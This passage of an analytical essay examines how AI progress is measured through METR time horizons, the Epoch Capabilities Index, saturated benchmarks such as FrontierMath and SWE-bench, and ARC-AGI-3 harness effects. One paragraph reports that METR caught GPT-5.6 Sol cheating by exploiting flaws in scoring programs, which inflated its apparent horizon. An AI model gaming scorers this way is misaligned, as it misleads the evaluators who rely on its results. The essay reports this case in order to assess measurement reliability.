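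2. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours.)
3. It runs the model six times on each task.
4. It fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
5. It takes the point where the curve crosses 50% as the horizon.

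The curve is logistic, which means that it falls smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones. One way to write it is

p(*t*) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*],

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and *k* equal to 1, a model completes two-thirds of one-hour tasks and one-third of four-hour tasks.

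Actual results are less smooth than the curve. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In a note on the measure's limitations, one of its main authors at METR (2026) explains that the horizon refers to human labour, not, as people often assume, to how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

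Most of the values below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from METR.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
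| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (interval 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours (interval 8.5 to 55) |

The intervals are wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. To fit the curve, it needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. By February, METR (2026) called the enlarged set nearly saturated, and since May it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. David Rein of METR stressed that the Opus 4.6 measurement was "extremely noisy."

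### How fast the horizon doubles

According to the original paper, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024. In the January 2026 update, the doubling time was 196 days over the whole series and 89 days for the period since 2024.

These figures differ mostly because they cover different periods. From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon in the table grew tenfold in 21 months, doubling every 6.3 months. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, it grew 18-fold in 14 months, doubling every 3.4 months. The pace changed with the first reasoning model, so the faster rate could be a new trend or a one-time gain from a new kind of training.

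Corrections to the method have mattered less. In March, METR (2026) fixed a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut removes about a third of one doubling, so it would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by only a few days.

Starting from 16 hours in mid-March 2026, the horizon has to double 3.4 times to reach a working month (about 167 hours) and seven times to reach a working year (about 2,000 hours). The table gives the resulting dates, with ranges calculated by starting from 8.5 or 55 hours instead.

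| Doubling time | Working month | Range | Working year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | August 2026 to April 2027 | November 2027 | June 2027 to February 2028 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | September 2026 to August 2027 | July 2028 | December 2027 to October 2028 |
| 7 months | March 2028 | February 2027 to September 2028 | April 2030 | March 2029 to October 2030 |

The interval from 8.5 to 55 hours spans 2.7 doublings, so uncertainty about the starting point moves each date by eight to 19 months. This uncertainty affects the date for a working-month horizon about as much as the choice of doubling time does, but the doubling time matters more for a working-year horizon because any error in the rate accumulates over seven doublings. Two of the earliest dates have already passed, but METR's tasks at the time were too short to confirm a horizon of a month.

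The ranges also don't account for cheating. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. A model might cheat, for example, by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. According to R&D World, the model's horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, which is METR's normal rule, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these numbers robust. Counting cheating as success instead of failure raises the estimate by about 4.6 doublings, equivalent to about 18 months of progress at four months per doubling.

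On November 20, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old set, along with more open-ended work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes some capabilities as still growing exponentially. The models' results on judgement were much weaker. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

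### One score from many benchmarks

Time horizons cover a single family of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more, since it draws on dozens of benchmarks. The method resembles the one examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In simplified form, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

1 / [1 + e^(−*a*·(*C* − *D*))],

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. An algorithm chooses all these values together so that the expected scores come as close as possible to the real ones. If a benchmark had a difficulty of 140 and *a* were 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 would score 50%, one at 150 would score 73% and one at 160 would score 88%. No model has to take every benchmark, because those that many models have taken connect the rest. Epoch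 fixed the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that Epoch estimates the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. This agrees well with METR's middle figure, but it is only modest support because the rule comes from the models METR tested.

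The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic rests partly on the company's own index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster by comparison. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, so outsiders can't judge how much these points matter. OpenAI's 16.4 points a year is well short of twice Epoch's 14, so neither the public trend nor a second company's figures yet show a similar doubling.

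It is less clear what the index measures. Psychologists call this a question of construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability its name suggests. Models that do better on one benchmark usually do better on others, so a single score can summarise them well. But the shared factor could be general reasoning, or it could be model size, spending and careful training on material that resembles benchmarks. All of these have grown together, so we can't tell from the correlation which is responsible. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only about one in six used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. An index built from such benchmarks shares their weaknesses, although errors specific to one benchmark partly cancel out.

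Models could also lack an ability for years without the index showing it. If every model scores near zero on a benchmark, the algorithm rates the benchmark as very difficult, and the models' capability scores hardly change. An ability that no benchmark tests doesn't affect the scores at all. So a rise of 14 points a year is good evidence of rapid improvement across what researchers test, but scores could keep rising at that rate while models still lacked some human ability.

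### Benchmarks that last a year

Karnofsky (2025) looked back over a decade of AI in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* and found that lasting benchmarks had become hard to create. AI systems had matched people on long-standing tests of image recognition, speech recognition and language understanding, and were mastering newer tests written for experts even faster. He doubted that this was only an artefact of measurement, because practical uses of AI were also growing.

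The pattern has continued since. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions by experts in more than 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25% between January and October 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Over the same months, the best score on FrontierMath, a collection of problems that take mathematicians hours or days, rose from about 10% to about 25%. Epoch added a harder fourth tier in July 2025, and the best model then solved about 5% of it. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on that tier and Epoch declared it saturated, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

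The scores at the start and end of that record come from different sets of questions. Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and released a corrected version in June 2026, which reduced the fourth tier from 50 problems to 43. Such errors usually lower scores, because a model gets no credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong. The real rise may therefore have been a little less steep than the recorded one from 5% to 97.6%, but the corrections couldn't explain most of it.

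An audit of SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of programming, found flaws that could make scores too low or too high. The benchmark gives a model 500 real problems from public software projects and runs hidden tests on its solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed. It found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is at least 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. To score above 84%, a model would have to remember the particular solutions that the faulty tests accept, or write them by chance. Near the top of the scale, a higher score might therefore reflect better recall rather than better programming. Epoch rated the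 benchmark "Flawed" in September.

Benchmarks have short lifetimes partly because of how people build them. Designers choose questions that current models fail but that a program can mark, which gives developers a clear target for training. Reinforcement learning also works best on such questions. A series of beaten benchmarks is therefore strong evidence that AI will master the next test of the same kind. It is weaker evidence about human cognition in general, because designers chose the tasks partly for how easily they could be scored.

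### From software to other abilities

METR acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than most jobs, which involve other people and goals that a program can't score. In the original study, AI agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks. The professionals METR timed were also new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new employee or a freelancer two hours. An expert who knows the project might need far less time.

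METR has also estimated horizons in other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends at very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon in some kind of work is 1,000 times shorter than in software, it is about ten doublings behind. If both horizons double every four months, that work would reach any given level about 40 months after software does. However, METR found these trends only in work it could measure, and there is hardly any trend to extrapolate for work such as choosing what to research or comforting a patient.

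Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. METR wants long tasks in which each step depends on earlier ones, such as finding the faults in a complicated system where every repair exposes another. It does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. A one-year horizon would describe a year of such dependent work done alone and without feedback, which few people do. Timing people on tasks of that length would also be very expensive, and METR would have to rely even more on estimates.

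### Half the time is a low bar

A horizon at 50% success is of little use to a company deciding whether it can leave a model unsupervised. Marcus writes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a programmer who checks every result can throw away the failures and still save a great deal of time, but a business that sends results straight to customers needs a success rate between 95% and 99.9%, depending on the field.

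The logistic curve gives a rough idea of how much the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success at about four hours. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, this makes *k* equal to 1 in the formula above. The horizon is then 50 minutes at 95% success, ten minutes at 99% and about one minute at 99.9%. These are only illustrations, because METR doesn't publish such figures and says that measuring them would take many more short tasks. They suggest that a model that completes half of all 16-hour tasks might still need supervision on a ten-minute one.

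METR replies that its 50% and 80% trends have been very similar, so it expects similar trends at higher levels of reliability. If that is right, a stricter standard would delay when systems reach a given time horizon but would not prevent them from reaching it. Raising the 99% horizon from ten minutes to 16 hours would take 6.6 doublings, or a little over two years at four months per doubling.

Data from inside AI companies give some reason to doubt it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's kind of curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The fit is crude because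 it uses only two points for each month, but it suggests that the horizon is growing about as fast in real research as on benchmarks, from a much lower level.

Naam calculates that agents can complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for vague requests and broken tools. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's results are 41 and 33 times longer. He cites an estimate that people's familiarity with their own projects could explain a gap of up to tenfold. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have on the METR trend. The curve fitted to OpenAI's October figures is flatter than the one for March, which is consistent with his finding that agents have improved more on long tasks than in reliability on short ones.

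Naam concludes that the famous charts are wrong about the real world, but the evidence for a large gap in level is stronger than the evidence for a lasting difference in rate. Four months is a short period, and according to iXBT, OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed the tasks they give the agents as the agents improved. If researchers now give agents their harder problems, the success rate will understate the progress. If the doublings continue, about five of them would close even a 33-fold gap.

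The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work, even within computer work at one company. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 72% at answering technical questions, but only 35% at launching training runs and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. A single horizon for "AI research" therefore combines jobs that agents can nearly do alone with jobs at which they usually fail.

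### Exponential growth and S-curves

Nothing grows exponentially forever, so the trend must bend somewhere. It would help to know whether it bends before or after models match people. An S-shaped curve starts out almost exactly like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling. In the simplest version, if *x* is the horizon that exponential growth would give and *L* is the ceiling, the S-curve gives

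*x* / (1 + *x*/*L*).

While *x* is small compared with *L*, the denominator is close to 1 and the two curves are nearly the same. The table compares an exponential that doubles every four months with S-curves that have ceilings of 200 and 2,000 hours.

| Months after March 2026 | Exponential | Ceiling of 200 hours | Ceiling of 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 15 hours | 16 hours |
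| 8 | 64 hours | 48 hours | 62 hours |
| 16 | 256 hours | 112 hours | 227 hours |
| 24 | 1,024 hours | 167 hours | 677 hours |

The three curves are very far apart two years on. But in March 2026 they differed by about an hour, and METR's interval for Mythos Preview was more than 46 hours wide, so no statistical method could have chosen between them using the horizon data alone. METR says it doesn't fit an S-curve because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because small changes in early data produce very different ceilings. This is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it isn't evidence that there is none.

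The same difficulty applies to curves that bend upwards. In the original paper, an exponential fitted the data much better than a hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity at a finite date. But that comparison used data only up to March 2025, and the faster doubling since o1 roughly resembles how a hyperbolic curve would start. To choose between the shapes, forecasters need evidence about causes, such as whether companies can keep buying more computing power and whether AI is speeding up its own development.

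### When trends have been too cautious

So far, people who extrapolated benchmark trends have more often guessed too low than too high. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, used the long-run trend to forecast a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of less than 15 hours. By early March, after METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she already thought her software forecasts were much too conservative, although she didn't take the exact number literally. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a bigger miss for a different horizon, measured on problems that a model solves without writing out any reasoning. From data up to April 2026, researchers had predicted that this horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September they estimated that Astra's was probably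 15 to 40 minutes.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation has a more basic flaw. He accepts that it works well for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, but argues that it can lead forecasters to imagine better versions of today's systems and miss abilities that don't exist yet. In an influential 2013 study, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could only do tasks for which a programmer could write down a rule for every contingency. Neural networks soon learned to do tasks for which nobody knew the rules. Economists then began to describe AI as a cheap way of making predictions, shortly before it began to write and draw. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do that didn't include answering questions, programming or mathematics.

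Erdil's main modern example is an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu multiplied the share of work exposed to AI, about 20%, by the share of that work that would be cheap enough to automate, 23%, and then by the likely savings. He counted no gains for the whole decade from tasks that AI couldn't yet do. Erdil thinks the result is reasonable for slightly better chatbots, but not for whatever AI will be able to do in ten years.

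For abilities that AI lacks entirely, Erdil would start from the human brain. By the middle estimates discussed earlier, companies already have enough computing power to match a brain's operations and its lifetime of learning, so they still need a good enough algorithm. Evolution produced one using at most 10⁴⁵ operations, a limit Erdil takes from thermodynamics. He guesses that AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations in total by 2025, and that this will grow about a thousandfold by 2030. If 15 more factors of ten remain and the discovery is equally likely in each, covering three gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by 2030. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher than 10% because engineers can make trade-offs that evolution couldn't.

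The weakest step is the assumption that each factor of ten is equally likely. It reflects ignorance about how hard the search is, and a forecaster could get almost any answer by expecting the algorithm to lie close to current methods or close to evolution's limit. Erdil's historical examples are stronger because they show that experts have repeatedly mistaken the limits of one method for the limits of machines.

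But his argument doesn't make the dates in the extrapolation table more reliable. If new abilities come from new methods, as he thinks, we can learn little from a trend in software tasks about when AI will gain an ability it lacks now. Marcus doubted the METR chart from the start, and wrote in *The latest AI scaling graph* that a graph can be intriguing without meaning very much. He and Erdil expect very different futures, but without contradicting their own views, both could refuse to forecast a missing ability by extrapolating from tasks that models already do.

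## Tests of what current systems still lack

Because an average can hide a missing ability, some researchers look for the gaps directly. *A Definition of AGI*, the 2025 scheme that gives ten abilities equal weight, adapts the tests that psychologists use on people. To find out whether a model can store memories, a tester might mention an address in the morning and ask for it in the evening. Another test is a card-sorting game with an unstated rule, which the player has to work out from simple feedback. People mark the results by hand, and the scheme's designers accept that other markers might reach different totals. They published these scores, each out of ten:

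| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving them | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total (out of 100) | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 improved on seven abilities and made no progress on the other three. It scored zero for storing memories, avoiding invented facts, adapting to an unstated rule, and visual reasoning, which includes mentally rotating a shape and folding a flat pattern into a cube. It lost seven points for speed, partly because it processed images and sound slowly, and faster hardware might recover those points. A system that can't retain what it learns has a more serious problem, since it starts each job without the knowledge it gained on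 earlier ones.

Nobody seems to have scored the 2026 models. The scheme's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses the 2025 scores. The profile is therefore more useful now as a list of possible gaps to check than as a description of current systems.

### Puzzles that people find easy

In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, released a test of a single ability, that of acquiring new skills efficiently. He had argued that this efficiency is what intelligence is, so a test should use problems that the system can't have prepared for. Each puzzle in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling every closed shape with yellow,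 then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no knowledge beyond basic ideas such as objects and symmetry, and people need about 30 seconds for each.

The puzzles in the first ARC-AGI test were very hard for computers. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that answered immediately did badly, whatever their size. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best contest score rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024, partly because entrants trained their models further on each puzzle's examples before the models answered. A preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored 76% at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88% at $20,000, passing the usual estimate of human performance for the first time, according to *ARC-AGI-2*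 (2025). One version of o3 that OpenAI later released to the public scored 53%. Leading models have since come close to full marks.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but used rules that combine several steps, and people took about five minutes per puzzle. ARC Prize (2025) confirmed that at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. eWeek reported that the human panel averaged 60%, while OpenAI's o1-pro scored 1%. The winner of that year's contest, which limited computing power, reached 24% with a model of only four billion parameters. Commercial reasoning models also improved quickly.

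The foundation suspects that some of this improvement came from training on ARC puzzles or similar ones. ARC's files represent colours as digits. When testers gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle as digits, without naming the benchmark or its colours, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, as ARC does, so its training data probably included a lot of ARC material. A developer could also use a model to generate millions of similar puzzles, keep the correct solutions and train on them, which would leave little to work out during the test. The use of ARC's colour code is good evidence that the model was familiar with ARC, but it doesn't show how much of the score came from that familiarity.

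ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the grids with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 board in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or even the goal. Later levels combine what the player learned on earlier ones. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the level's score is

(*h*/*a*)²,

with a cap on the reward for beating the baseline. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

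The foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, which was the designers' condition for keeping it. The baseline for a level is roughly the median among those who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. On the forum LessWrong, momom2 compares the method to p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. This criticism of the headline comparison with people is partly fair, but it doesn't affect comparisons between models, because the same rule applies to all of them.

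When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.5%. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how they failed, based on 160 replays and reasoning records. In one game Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while acting on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push objects and match their shapes, and it never recovered from its mistake. Both models also misidentified unfamiliar games as familiar ones such as Tetris and Breakout. By the end of July GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%.

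### Why Astra has two scores

OpenAI had looked into Sol's low score in July. After every move, the test's official harness deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. Sol therefore had to work out the game again on every turn. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and the software summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much.

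ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares similar arrangements. Its Standard harness carries forward the notes the model writes. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. The scores below are for different reasoning settings, which control how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
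|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better with reasoning set to "none" and its memory preserved than at maximum effort without preserved memory. It therefore mainly lacked continuity of memory under the Standard harness.

Which figure is better depends on the comparison. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW itself, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times Sol's result. But the people in the study remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparisons with people. ARC Prize maintains that a future AGI should manage with its own notes. That is a reasonable requirement for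 a machine, but nobody knows how well people would do under it.

A harness can also contain strategies devised by its human designers. Before launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested those harnesses on other games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, so its designers' strategies helped only where they happened to fit. This objection doesn't apply to Astra's 99.9%, because the Provider Adapter manages memory and contains no advice about the games. Astra is also unlikely to have memorised solutions, because the games were private, though outsiders can't rule out that it was trained on many similar games.

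### Learning from a few examples

With its memory preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the games' levels, and about half as many on average. This contradicted ARC Prize's prediction that AI would still need more actions than people even after it could finish the games. Astra tracked each game's objects, rules and planned moves in its own compact algebraic shorthand.

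The 99.9% run was efficient in moves but expensive. It cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its human participants about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. This comparison also leaves out training. A child hears and reads perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, whereas developers train large models on ten trillion tokens or more, about 100,000 times as much. So a model may now learn a new game in fewer moves than a person, but it needed far more experience to gain that ability. For whether AI can match adults, the efficiency of the finished system matters most. The amount of data needed for the original training becomes important in fields where trillions of tokens don't exist.

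In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the engineer Mithil Vakde describes an attempt to find out how much a network can learn from very little data. He trained a small transformer from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles, using one graphics card for 90 minutes, and it scored 44% on the public test. The result is encouraging for the efficiency of neural networks, but a program trained only on coloured grids can't be generally intelligent, so scoring 44% on ARC-AGI-1 evidently doesn't require general intelligence. The same method scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

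### Learning on the job

*Understanding AI Trajectories*, a September 2025 report by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute, judged that AI systems lacked the general abilities needed to automate intellectual work on a large scale. It identified four limitations: poor performance on certain kinds of task, insufficient reliability, insufficient adaptability, and little capacity for original insight. More computing power had driven much of the progress in these areas, and Heitmann and colleagues expected that to continue, but they were uncertain how much of the remaining progress would need fundamentally new research.

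Adaptability has clearly improved since, at least over the length of a game. But ARC-AGI-3's designers aimed for games that people could finish in about 20 minutes, while a job lasts months or years. A deployed model's parameters normally stay fixed, so whatever it learns from its work has to go into its context window (the text it can take in at once) or into searchable files. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strength to hide a weakness. It describes long contexts as expensive and impractical for work that builds up over days or weeks.

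A rough calculation supports them. Chan and colleagues put a day of a researcher's work at 500,000 tokens. Most of the leading models in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a ranking from late November, have a context window of about a million tokens, which would hold two such days. A working month would take about ten million, so the software would have to summarise or discard 90% of it. Good summaries may keep the most useful tenth. A person also forgets most of a month, but usually gets better at the work. An employee who kept perfect minutes but never improved with practice would pass many of the tests of memory storage and still lack what an employer means by experience.

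One possible remedy is a small add-on network that keeps adjusting as the model works. Researchers could test any remedy by giving a model the same kind of work for three months and measuring whether it needs less correction in the third month than in the first. Astra's games can't be used to test this because none lasts long enough.

### Seeing and acting

GPT-5 scored zero for visual reasoning. Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is limited evidence of this ability, because the harness described each board in text. Other games provide better evidence. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed from the screen image alone and beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after its training data ended. A model that couldn't interpret pictures would not get far in either game. But neither requires much mental rotation or folding, so a model could finish both and still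 fail the tasks on which GPT-5 scored zero.

Hendrycks and colleagues exclude six physical or sensory abilities, including touch, smell and bodily coordination, from a standard list of 16, because they want to measure the mind rather than its "actuators or sensors". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) instead gives sensory and motor abilities, including vision, half of its score for generality. A system that had full marks for reasoning, language and mathematics but could neither see nor move would score 50%.

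Robots are still well behind chatbots. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest with 50 simulated household chores such as tidying and cooking, the winning program earned 26% of the available credit. Automated driving has gone better. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, though they can't yet drive in all conditions, which is the standard LeCun sets. Developers have much less data on movement than on text, and mistakes in the physical world do more damage. These look like practical obstacles, but removing them may take longer than improving chatbots did.

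### Reliability and original insight

Models still state falsehoods with confidence. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scores this from −100 to +100. The best score by early November 2026 was 54, from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). The original version of the test adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for admitting ignorance. Under that rule, a model would score 54 if it answered 70% of the questions correctly, got 16% wrong and declined the rest. The questions are deliberately difficult, so the error rate in ordinary use should be lower.

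TNW reports that Astra's hallucination rate on the firm's knowledge test was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. OpenAI reported a rate of 4.2% for Astra on an internal benchmark, but two Stanford researchers complained that the documentation omitted the number of questions. The benchmarks measure different things, so the figures don't necessarily conflict, but a buyer who saw only one would be misled.

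Of the four limitations in the UK report, the shortage of original insight now looks the most out of date, at least in mathematics. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open since the 1970s, and Anthropic's work on the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. *ARC-AGI-3*, written before either result, argues that reasoning models can automate a field if they already know enough about it and can check their answers exactly, but that they cannot yet produce innovations that change a whole field. Mathematics meets both conditions, which may explain the two results. Models also know enough about designing evaluations, but they have no exact way to check whether an evaluation is good, and they failed at this task in METR's test.

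People also reason much better about familiar matters, so the same paper overstates the contrast with models when it describes human reasoning as not bound by what people know about a subject. A fairer description of the remaining gap is that models have solved hard problems that people posed but have less of a record of finding problems worth posing. Hassabis has suggested testing this by training a model only on what people knew in about 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

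### Whole jobs

Most paid work combines several of these abilities. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues released in October 2025, contains 240 paid projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as architecture, animation and product design. Half had taken a person more than about 11 hours. Human judges compared each AI system's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Models were already completing software tasks of several hours, so their success there had carried over very little to these other kinds of long work. The result predates all 2026 models, so it can't show how well current systems perform.

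Computer use is a narrower test, covering the clicking, typing and reading of screens that office work involves. In the original OSWorld benchmark of 2024, people completed 72% of 369 such tasks and the best model completed 12%. OpenAI now calls Astra the world's best model for using a computer. According to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*, OpenAI also reports that its cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra had an error rate of 16.7% on an internal benchmark, down from 53.6% for the previous version. If those error rates applied to each step of a ten-step job, the older model would finish about one job in 2,000 and the newer one about one in six, which is a large improvement but still too unreliable to work unsupervised.

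A new flagship model can also improve on some tasks and get worse on others. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Astra beat its predecessor by about 80 Elo points on long knowledge-work tasks, which means judges would prefer its work roughly 61% of the time. On a set of tasks weighted by economic value, it trailed its predecessor by about the same amount.

### What a shrinking list of gaps means

The consultancy Forrester thinks critics keep raising the standard for AGI. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* observes that Marcus helped to write *A Definition of AGI* and then turned to the ten tasks in his bet, several of which Forrester considers closer to superintelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation raises its standard openly. It says it aims to measure whatever gap remains, and it warned at ARC-AGI-3's launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system was AGI. New tests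 are reasonable if their purpose is to find weaknesses, but they become a problem when a sceptic treats each one as decisive until a model passes it.

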